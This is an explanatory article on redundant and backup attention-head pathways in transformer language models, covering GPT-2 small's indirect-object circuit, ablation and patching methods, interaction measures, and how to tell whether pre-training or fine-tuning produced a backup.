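# Redundant pathways in transformer language models: finding backup circuits and telling whether pre-training or fine-tuning made them

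## What a redundant pathway is and why its origin matters

A redundant pathway in a transformer language model is a group of components that can produce a behaviour the model can also produce another way. Researchers tend to notice one when they switch off the components that seem responsible for a behaviour and the behaviour barely changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace this observation to two 2019 studies, by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues. Both teams found that they could remove most of the attention heads in a trained transformer without a catastrophic loss of performance. So models have spare capacity, but these results don't show which head can replace which on a given behaviour, or at what stage of training the spare capacity arose.

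### How a transformer adds up its output

A language model receives a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. If x is the stream at one token's position, a layer with 12 heads changes it like this, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

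x after the layer = x before the layer + (head 0 + head 1 + … + head 11) + MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token ("attends" to it), reads from the stream at the tokens with high weights, and writes a transformed copy into the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so none depends on another's output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

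Redundancy arises easily in this additive design. Two heads that write the same vector have the same effect on everything downstream, so either can substitute for the other. Later heads read the running total, so their output can change when an earlier head's contribution is missing.

Ablation, or lesioning, means replacing a component's output with an uninformative value during a forward pass (one run of the model on one input) to see what changes. The crudest value is zero, but later layers may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and zero removes that constant along with the information. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a set of reference sentences, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between sentences. A single lesion ablates one head, and a joint lesion ablates several in the same pass. The damage D(S) is the fall in the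 behaviour's score after ablating the set of heads S.

Developers first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train its weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add or renumber heads, so a researcher can compare the same head in the base and fine-tuned models, though it may not have the same function in both.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

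The best-documented case of backup heads comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

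Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Under the softmax, a logit difference of d makes the correct name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, a ratio of about 35 to 1, and ranks the correct name higher in 99.3% of them. The score compares only the two names. The correct name's average probability is 49%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens, and a lesion could shift that half without changing the logit difference.

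A circuit is a subset of a model's components that someone claims carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together they find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one. Each head's label gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job in the sample sentence |
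|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, for the induction heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the repetition by another route, through the token that followed the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
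| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and more once the name movers are gone |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These four heads write two kinds of signal, one for which name to avoid and one for that name's position. The position signal has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues reversed each signal separately, they found that the logit difference was approximately a weighted sum, with a weight of 2.31 on the position term and 0.99 on the name term. The name movers then copy whatever name they attend to. In a test of copying alone, the input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less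 than 20% for an average head.

The negative name movers work against the right answer. The researchers guess that these heads hedge the prediction, which limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong. They matter for studying redundancy because a head that opposes a signal may write less once the signal is gone. The score can then recover even though no spare head has replaced the lost one.

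The researchers found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Four of the backups (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. The others vary. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favors the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. A head is therefore called a backup because of what it contributes after other heads are removed, and it need not work the same way they did.

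IOI is a convenient example because it provides a documented answer for testing methods that find backups. It is less typical of language model behaviour, since the sentences come from 15 templates with single-token names and GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than current models.

### Three arrangements under one name

Researchers use "redundancy" for at least three arrangements, and the same lesions give different results in each. Take two heads, A and B, and a behaviour with a logit difference of 3 that disappears when both are gone. The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B). In idealised form:

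| Arrangement | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: both contribute all the time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup: B contributes only after A is lost | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Jointly necessary: same information, neither enough alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, formalize this with logic gates in which two senders feed one receiver. In an ADDER gate the senders' effects sum, in an OR gate either sender suffices, and in an AND gate the receiver has an effect only when both senders are present. The three gates produce the three rows of the table. The researchers sorted the connections in language-model circuits by gate and found that OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the behaviour required.

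Unlike the inputs to an OR gate, a primary component and its backup have different roles. In the intact GPT-2 small, the name movers do most of the writing and the backups do little. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish primary components from dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Lesions alone don't always show which is which. In the backup row of the table, for example, A and B have identical scores, so identifying the primary head requires measuring what each head writes in the intact model.

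Real circuits combine these arrangements. The three name movers all write the correct name in the intact model, so they work in parallel, and the backup name movers serve as a reserve for all three. Earlier in the circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads also work in parallel, since both supply the position of the first "John". Not everyone accepts that backups switch on at all. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that seven of the ten testable IOI heads are counterweights, which already oppose a signal in the intact model and stop opposing it when the signal is removed.

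Jointly necessary heads are the easiest to mistake for redundant ones, because their similar outputs suggest that one is a spare copy of the other. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. Two of its first-layer heads write nearly parallel vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction). The sums they report imply that removing one head lowers the logit difference by 1.51, removing the other lowers it by 0.73, and removing both lowers it by 0.73. Rai and Ganguly read the negative interaction, −1.51, as redundancy in which each head partly compensates for the other. But if the heads compensated for each other, removing either one alone should have a small effect and removing both should have a larger one. Here, removing either head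 alone lowers the logit difference at least as much as removing both.

Oddly, in all four same-layer pairs tested, the joint damage is also within 0.001 of the damage from ablating one of the two heads alone. Real dependence between heads might produce such a match once, but a script in which the second ablation overwrites the first would produce it every time. Someone should therefore rerun the joint ablations before treating these pairs as evidence of any arrangement. This is a good reason to ask for D(A), D(B) and D(A and B) separately whenever a paper reports redundancy.

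### The possible histories of a redundant pathway

When a fine-tuned model has a redundant pathway, the redundancy is pre-existing if the model had it before the fine-tuning in question, and fine-tuning-induced if the base model lacks it. A pathway's role can also change between the two models, so there are five possible histories.

- Inherited. Pre-training produced the pathway and fine-tuning left it alone. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) shows one way in which pre-training can leave a second route behind. In the open model Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 at first carry almost all the information that makes a verb agree in number with its subject. By training step 18,000 a head in layer 13 has become the most important, and it stays so to the end, while one of the earlier two persists as a weaker channel. That channel still contributes in the intact model,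 so it is evidence of parallel heads and not yet of a backup.

- Inherited and strengthened. The same heads do the same job with more effect. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) reports that a base model's circuit for entity tracking (keeping track of what is where in a described scene) survived in three fine-tuned models with its function unchanged, and that the fine-tuned circuits had additional components.

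- Promoted. A backup head in the base model becomes a primary head in the fine-tuned one. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, the backup name mover 10.10 behaved like a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the score had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. Promotion can reduce redundancy, since a head already at work in the intact model is no longer fully in reserve.

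- New. Fine-tuning builds a pathway that the base model did not have. Chhabra and colleagues also found heads outside the original circuit that had taken up the same jobs as the heads inside it.

- Lost. The base model had the pathway and the fine-tuned model does not. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences that ended in a random name, the name movers stopped copying the correct one. A short retraining on correct sentences brought the original mechanism back, so a loss of this kind need not be permanent. In that experiment the primary heads failed. For redundancy to be lost, the primary heads could go on working while the backups no longer compensated for their removal.

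New and promoted pathways are easy to confuse because both involve a head that matters in the fine-tuned model but seemed not to matter in the base model. Calling the head new is a guess unless someone has ablated the base model's primary heads to check whether it was already a backup there.

A claim to have located or removed a behaviour is false if it overlooks a redundant pathway. Someone who deleted the three name movers and announced that GPT-2 small could no longer identify indirect objects would be wrong, because the backups would still supply most of the answer. The pathway's origin determines where to look for a remedy. If the base model already had it, cleaning the fine-tuning data will not remove it, and other models tuned from the same base may well share it. If fine-tuning created it, the remedy is to change the fine-tuning data or procedure, starting again from the base model,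 which lacks the pathway. Experiments on the finished model alone cannot distinguish these cases. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) say of their own work on medical language models that intervening on a final checkpoint measures what that checkpoint relies on now, and that attributing this to a stage of training requires a comparison with the base model. They ran that comparison but did not name a stage, because the components they had picked out in the base models were too weakly identified to support it.

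## Removing one head at a time, and what it misses

The search for the heads behind a behaviour usually starts with ablating one head at a time, which takes little compute and gives results that are easy to interpret. A researcher chooses the prompts, a way to score the answers, and a value to replace each head's output. They then ablate each head in turn to get its damage score, and compare the highest scores with those of randomly chosen heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so scoring them all takes 144 ablated runs over the same prompts. A mistake at any step can put the wrong heads at the top of the ranking. Even without mistakes, the ranking will miss dormant backups, because removing a head that contributes nothing does no damage.

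### The prompts and the score

Many researchers take the replacement value for a head's output from a second, contrasting prompt. The replacement can then affect the model's answer only if the head's output differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several contrasts for indirect object identification. If the second prompt swaps "Mary" and "John" throughout, the answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but stays in the same place. A head that carries only the names' positions therefore has the same output on both prompts and appears to do nothing. In GPT-2 small, this would hide the position signal, the stronger of the two signals that the S-inhibition heads write. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several contrasts, using narrow ones to search for components and broad ones to confirm a finished circuit.

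The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, is a useful score because heads add to it directly. A head that always writes +1 in favour of the right name gets a score of 1 whatever the other heads do. Probability is harder to interpret, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can fall either because the right name's logit fell or because the wrong name's rose, so it's worth checking the two logits separately.

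Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage from removing a single head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on addition, where it got 0% right, and on a copying task, where it got 99.5% right. (The model saw four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth.) Accuracy can't fall below 0%, while near 100% removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any answer. A sign of either problem is that the measured damage is almost exactly zero for nearly every head. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change on both tasks. Researchers who have to use accuracy can choose items of middling difficulty, as *Thought Anchors* (2025) did by selecting 32 mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

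### The replacement value

Besides zero and the mean, researchers use at least three other replacement values.

| Replacement | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no reference data and removes everything | Also removes the constant that later layers may depend on |
| Mean | Keeps the constant | The average may be a value that no real input produces |
| Output on a random other prompt | A value that really occurs | Brings in information about the other prompt |
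| Output on a matched prompt | Isolates one difference between the prompts | Needs a well-made pair, and may still carry information about the original |
| Optimised constant | Does the least damage of any value that ignores the input | Needs fitting for every head and task |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why these values give different results. Replacing a head's output deletes the information it carried, but can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If a name mover's output is replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice, the model loses "Mary" and also receives "Alice". Only the loss of "Mary" measures what the head contributed. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that hurts the model least. Any other replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes just as much information, so they attribute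 its extra damage to spoofing.

That extra damage is large. For the median component of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the optimised constant did 33% as much damage as the mean, 18% as much as a random prompt's output and 11% as much as zero. The choice of replacement also changed how components ranked. Li and Janson found that the rankings correlated with those from matched-prompt ablation at 0.91 for the optimised constant, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero. They counted any departure from the intact model's predictions as damage, so the percentages may not hold for the logit difference.

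Replacing a head's output with an optimised constant is a poor way to find backups. The fitting procedure minimises the damage measured after all later layers have run, so it may choose a value that lets the backups compensate especially well. The remaining damage is therefore a cautious estimate of what the head contributes.

Researchers differ on what to substitute for a removed head's output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations it could really have. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeros so disruptive that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) stayed with zeros because the mean ablations its researchers tried often barely separated one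 group of heads from another.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that mattered most for school mathematics problems. The score fell by 41% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36% when means did, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. Running two replacements is an easy check, and a head that ranks high under only one of them is suspect.

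### Ablating the right thing

The ablation code can be wrong. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector, then uses a single matrix to mix them into the residual stream. To remove one head, the code must zero that head's slice of the vector before the matrix is applied. If it zeros the same positions in the matrix's output instead, it removes a little of every head.

Huang found the second version in an existing script and compared the two. Across all 144 heads, their damage scores had a correlation of 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty results would not have looked odd, since they too consisted of a few large numbers and many small ones. Huang's remedy is an automatic test to check that the right slice is zero before the matrix is applied, the other slices are unchanged, and removing the intervention restores the original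 output exactly.

### Random heads as a control

Some head always ranks as the most damaging to remove, so its effect should be compared with that of randomly chosen heads. Huang picked the five most damaging heads using half of the copying prompts and measured them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five, which averaged 0.051. No random set reached 0.412. Matching by layer was important because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb all the later layers.

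So these heads matter more than arbitrary ones, but they may matter for nearly everything. When Huang subtracted the damage that removing the same heads did to addition, their advantage over random sets was weak (p = 0.078), and in a larger rerun it was weaker still (p = 0.274). Huang also scored each set by averaging the effects of removing its heads one at a time. Huang never removed a whole set together, so the comparison doesn't test for redundancy.

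Matching controls by layer leaves few controls for a single head. In a layer of 12 heads there are only 11 others, so even a head that does more damage than all of them can't get a p-value below 1/12, or about 0.08. Reporting where the head ranks among them and how large the gap is would be more informative. Large sets of heads can also have too few controls. *Thought Anchors* removed 512 heads, including more than half of the heads in some late layers, so its control sets in those layers had to include some of the selected heads.

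Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that one random draw isn't enough for models that read both images and text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they selected 12 sets of 100 heads that attend to the relevant part of an image, using a different variant of the selection score for each set. They then tested the sets by steering and masking. Steering forces the heads to attend to a chosen region, and its score is the probability of the right answer when that region is the correct one minus the probability when it is a wrong one. Masking stops the heads from attending to the image.

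Under steering, single random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its random counterparts. Two earlier studies of such heads each compared their selection with only one random set, so the selection could have looked excellent or useless depending on the draw. The result was much clearer under masking, where the random sets scored close to zero and two selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, higher than all 250 of their controls. After correction for 12 comparisons, the p-value is 0.048, the smallest that 250 draws can produce.

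Kadir and Sonntag steered at the very high strength used in earlier work, though in a small trial at lower strength, some selected sets did seem to stand out. Their numbers don't carry over to single heads in a language model, because they studied large sets in another kind of model. But a test of single heads still needs many random draws to show how widely random heads vary under an intervention.

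### Direct and total effect

A lesion changes the logits by two routes. The head's own vector disappears from the final sum, which is its direct effect. Every later component that reads the stream also receives a different input and may write something different, which is the indirect effect. The damage D(A) measures the total:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

To estimate the direct effect, a researcher takes the vector the head writes in the intact model and calculates how much it adds to the logit difference, leaving the later layers as they were. To estimate the total effect, the researcher has to run the later layers again.

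The direct effect of a head and the damage from removing it differ when later heads compensate. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head makes up 70% of that after the first is removed, the direct effect is 3, the indirect effect is −2.1, and the damage is only 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda quote the 70% figure from a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues and find it reassuring, because the remaining 30% is usually large enough to see. But the visible damage can be much smaller, as with the 5% fall after removing GPT-2 small's three name movers.

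A large direct effect with a small total effect is therefore a good reason to look for compensation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for individual neurons in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, but two neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so later layers cancelled most of what those two wrote. A high ratio doesn't show whether a backup or a counterweight is the cause. The direct effect also can't replace the total effect. The S-inhibition heads work by influencing the name movers, so measuring only direct effects would miss much of what they do.

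### Removable alone does not mean unused

The best-known result from removing single heads is in Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They zeroed the 96 encoder self-attention heads of an English-to-French translation transformer one at a time. The encoder is the half of the model that processes the English input. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the largest fall from removing a head was 0.53 points. Only eight of the 96 removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01), and four of them improved it. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 at that threshold.

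Michel and colleagues described a head with no measurable effect as "redundant given the rest of the model", so it may still matter once other heads are removed. When they removed heads cumulatively from the whole translation model, starting with those that seemed least important, they could take out about 20% before the translations got noticeably worse. For BERT, a text-classification model, the limit was about 40%. Beyond these limits, performance dropped sharply. In one layer of the translation model, keeping only the best head lowered the translation score by 13.56 points. Most heads could be removed individually without loss, but not all together, so some of them must have been in use.

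This sharp drop doesn't prove that there are backups either. If a hundred heads each contributed a little, independently, removing any one would have no significant effect, but removing them all would cause a large drop even though their interaction is zero. A head can also seem useless because few test examples need it, or because it helps on some sentences and hurts on others. Kadem and Zheng argue that when one head can substitute for another, the importance of each depends on which other heads are present, so removing a single head measures its importance only with all the others present.

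### Switching on one head at a time

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) compared removing one head at a time with the opposite test. The researchers trained a small two-layer transformer, with eight heads in its second layer, on a matching task. The model saw two images, each followed by an arbitrary label, then saw one of the images again and had to give its label. The second-layer heads learned to find where the image had appeared earlier and copy the label that followed it, and the model reached 99.99% accuracy.

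When the researchers removed one second-layer head at a time, accuracy hardly changed, except that removing Head 3, the strongest, lowered it by one or two percentage points. The other seven heads seemed to do nothing in this test, but several did well alone when the researchers turned off the rest of the second layer and left the first layer intact. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy. Heads that attended more strongly to the right label over the wrong one tended to do better alone. With only Head 3 removed, the other seven together were about as accurate as Head 3 alone.

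Singh and colleagues conclude that relying on lesions alone can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that have a function. The lesions may have missed some effects because accuracy can stay near 100% even as confidence in the correct answer falls. But this ceiling effect can't explain why single heads solved the task unaided. The researchers also trained new networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't needed to reach that accuracy.

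A lesion tests necessity: whether the behaviour fails without the head. Leaving one head on tests sufficiency: whether the head can support the behaviour when its alternatives are gone. Another sufficiency test copies a head's output from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, to see whether it restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that necessity and sufficiency tests find different things in AND and OR arrangements. A dormant backup adds a further complication. In idealised form:

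| Test on one head | Two active heads, either enough | Active primary, dormant backup | Two heads, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | No effect for either | Little effect for either | Behaviour fails for either |
| Copy its normal output into a corrupted run | Either restores the behaviour | Only the primary restores it | Neither restores it |
| Leave it on and turn its alternatives off | Either works | Either works | Neither works |

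The copying test fails for a dormant backup head because the head writes almost nothing in the normal run, leaving almost nothing to copy. The one-head-on test can succeed because the backup recomputes its output without the primary head's output in its input.

That test shows what a head can do, not what it does in the intact model, and it misses heads that work only in combination. Turning off many heads also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so a failure may come from the disruption rather than the head. The result also depends on which parts of the model stay on. Singh and colleagues kept the first layer, which the second-layer heads depend on. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), which studied a protein sequence model, used a stricter version that zeroed everything outside a proposed circuit.

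### Gradient shortcuts

Removing 144 heads one by one is easy, but the cost grows with the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, involves 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when a component's output changes slightly:

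estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient of the score

Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. Michel and colleagues had already used the same formula to rank heads for removal, with zero as the replacement. They averaged absolute values so that helpful and harmful effects didn't cancel.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can misestimate the effect of an ablation, which is a large one. Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can miss important components when attention is saturated (so strongly fixed on one token that a small change has no effect), or when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. They corrected for both problems and recommend checking the top candidates by actually ablating them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes flagging doubtful estimates with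 a reliability score and recalculating only those more exactly. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), just four components accounted for 80% of the error.

These corrections all bring the estimate closer to the result of a single lesion, so even a perfect estimate would miss what a single lesion misses. A dormant backup's normal output is close to its replacement, so the first factor in the formula is almost zero whatever the gradient is. Any score computed from the intact model alone provably has this limit. A primary head also looks unimportant, as it does under ablation, if its backup compensates even for small losses, because the gradient includes that compensation. If the backup responds only to a large loss, the gradient doesn't include the compensation, and the primary head scores higher than it would under ablation.

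Kramár and colleagues also put an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. They ablate random subsets of the remaining components and compare the runs that include a given component with those that don't. They show that this estimate is unbiased when the effects of different components add up, but redundancy violates that assumption.

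## Removing heads together and finding the backups

Removing one head at a time misses dormant backups, so finding them requires removing heads together. One head might account for all the damage from a joint removal, so researchers compare that damage with the damage from removing each head alone. They calculate the interaction, D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B), where D is the damage from removing the heads in parentheses. The interaction is positive when removing both heads does more damage than the sum of the two separate removals, and negative when it does less.

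### The same two heads can give any of the three results

Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer that shows where the sign comes from. Two heads each write the number 1, and a later component, the receiver, applies a rule to their total, x. The total is 2 in the intact model, 1 after either single lesion and 0 after the joint lesion. In each row below, the receiver's output starts at 1 and the joint lesion takes it to 0, so full damage is 1. (The ADDER row uses simpler numbers than the original.)

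| Gate | Receiver's rule | D(A) | D(B) | D(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either head suffices | x, but never more than 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND: both heads necessary | x − 1, but never less than 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER: contributions add | x / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The two heads are identical in every row, and only the component that receives their signal differs. Whether one head can replace another therefore depends on how much of the signal the later components need, which can only be found by removing heads.

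An interaction of zero between two heads doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose three heads do the same job and any one of them suffices. Removing any one or two of them does no damage, so every pair has an interaction of zero. The redundancy shows up only when all three are removed.

### Which sign means redundancy

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for both positive and negative interactions, but a negative interaction between two heads is no evidence that one backs up the other. Someone looking for backups expects a positive interaction. Rai and Ganguly used the word for a negative one in their study of a particle classifier. The reasoning behind that usage is that if two heads carry the same information, the second lesion destroys something the first has already destroyed, so their damages overlap. The AND row shows the same overlap, even though neither head there can replace the other.

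It can arise in at least three ways:

- The behaviour needs both heads, as in an AND gate.
- One head feeds the other. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, for example, so removing either group breaks the same route.
- A third head compensates more for losing both than for losing one. If A and B each contribute 1, and a backup C supplies nothing after a single loss but 1.5 after a double loss, the damages are 1, 1 and 0.5, and the interaction is −1.5. There is a backup in this case, but it is outside the pair.

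Limits on the score can make the measured interaction between two heads positive or negative even when their contributions simply add. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, while the rest of the model subtracts 1 on an easy prompt and 3 on a hard one. The model is right whenever the logit difference is above zero.

| Prompt | Intact | One head removed | Both removed | Interaction in logit difference | Interaction in accuracy |
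|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3, right | 1, right | −1, wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Hard | 1, right | −1, wrong | −3, wrong | 0 | −1 |

Measured by accuracy, the heads look like backups on the easy prompt, where single lesions barely change the score because it is at its ceiling. They look jointly necessary on the hard prompt, where one lesion takes the score to its floor and the second can't lower it further. The logit difference has no hard floor, but it tends towards zero once the model has no information about which name is right, so it can also level off. Reports of an interaction should therefore include the intact score, so that readers can check that it had room to fall.

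### Sorting a circuit's connections by gate

The heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues instead make single changes from two starting points. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces the activation on one connection between two components with the activation from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with a run on the altered prompt and restores one connection to its normal activation.

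Noising tests whether a connection is necessary, so it detects the inputs to an AND gate. Denoising tests whether one is sufficient, so it detects the inputs to an OR gate. Both methods detect the inputs to an ADDER gate. The researchers therefore label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They checked these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver, and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had a clearly larger effect than removing one. These results match the table of gates, but they confirm the labels only as groups, not individually.

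The label of a single connection is less certain because it depends on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ordinary ADDER connections appear only on the noising list and look like AND. Chen and colleagues kept the two lists about equally long because this gave acceptably few mismatches in a test with 100 connections. A researcher relying on a particular OR gate should still test it by removing its inputs together.

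In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly joined heads in nearby layers. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. At one AND gate, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. One search method found nearly equal numbers of all three gate types, while the other two found far fewer OR connections, so any estimate of the share of redundant connections depends partly on the search method.

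This work also explains why standard searches leave out redundant parts. A greedy search tries deleting connections one at a time and makes each deletion permanent if it does little harm. At an OR gate, it deletes every input except the last one it tries, so the order of the search determines which input survives. Gradient estimates leave all the other connections in place, so they find none of the inputs. Repeating a search with different random settings can therefore give a hint of redundancy with little effort. Chen and colleagues compared 30 circuits from each version of a search and found that circuits from noising alone differed from one another more than those from noising and denoising combined. For one method, with circuits of 5,000 connections on IOI, the average difference between two circuits was about 510 connections larger with noising alone.

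Denoising works like the copying test for single heads, so it can still miss a dormant backup. Chen and colleagues define an OR gate as one where the receiver keeps its effect as long as at least one sender remains. This definition suits senders that are already active. To find a head that starts contributing only after other heads are removed, a researcher has to remove those heads.

### How the backup name movers came to light

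Wang and colleagues removed the heads they already knew about and repeated their search. They searched with path patching, which measures a head's direct effect on the logits. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They held all other heads at their normal outputs, so the change could reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The three name movers were the heads whose substitution lowered the logit difference most.

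To check for copies they had missed, the researchers ablated all three heads together, replacing each head's output with its mean over three-name sentences with the same template. The logit difference fell by only 5%, so they ran path patching again on the ablated model. Heads that had contributed slightly before the ablation were now the main contributors.

Some S-inhibition heads also appeared on the new list. Wang and colleagues excluded every head that already had a role in the circuit and kept the eight others with a direct effect above 2%. They call this choice arbitrary and say that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior. A lower cutoff could have given a longer list, so these eight may not be all the backups.

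After the lesion, both negative name movers also suppressed the correct name less, and one of them, 10.7, began to promote it. Part of the recovery may therefore come from this weaker suppression. The researchers suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they didn't test this.

### What the joint lesions add up to

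Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by their direct effects. Gong and colleagues later removed the name movers and the backups, separately and together, and compared the damage from each joint removal with the sum of the damages from removing the same heads one at a time. With no heads removed, the logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head damages | Joint damage |
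|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks redundant when tested by itself, because removing its heads together does about as much damage as the sum of removing them one at a time. The interaction between the name movers (A) and the backups (B) is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, so removing both groups does more damage than the two separate removals combined. Random sets of 11 heads were roughly additive, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the interaction.

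About half of the logit difference survives even this lesion, which suggests that the eleven heads aren't the whole story. Gong and colleagues' measurements of direct contributions to the logit difference point the same way:

| Heads | Before removing the name movers | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution to the logit difference rose by about 1.1, and that of all the other heads combined rose by about 1.2, so roughly half of the compensation among heads came from outside the list of backups. The backups were also already active before the lesion. Their outputs grew by only 15% in size, on average, while their contribution to the logit difference tripled.

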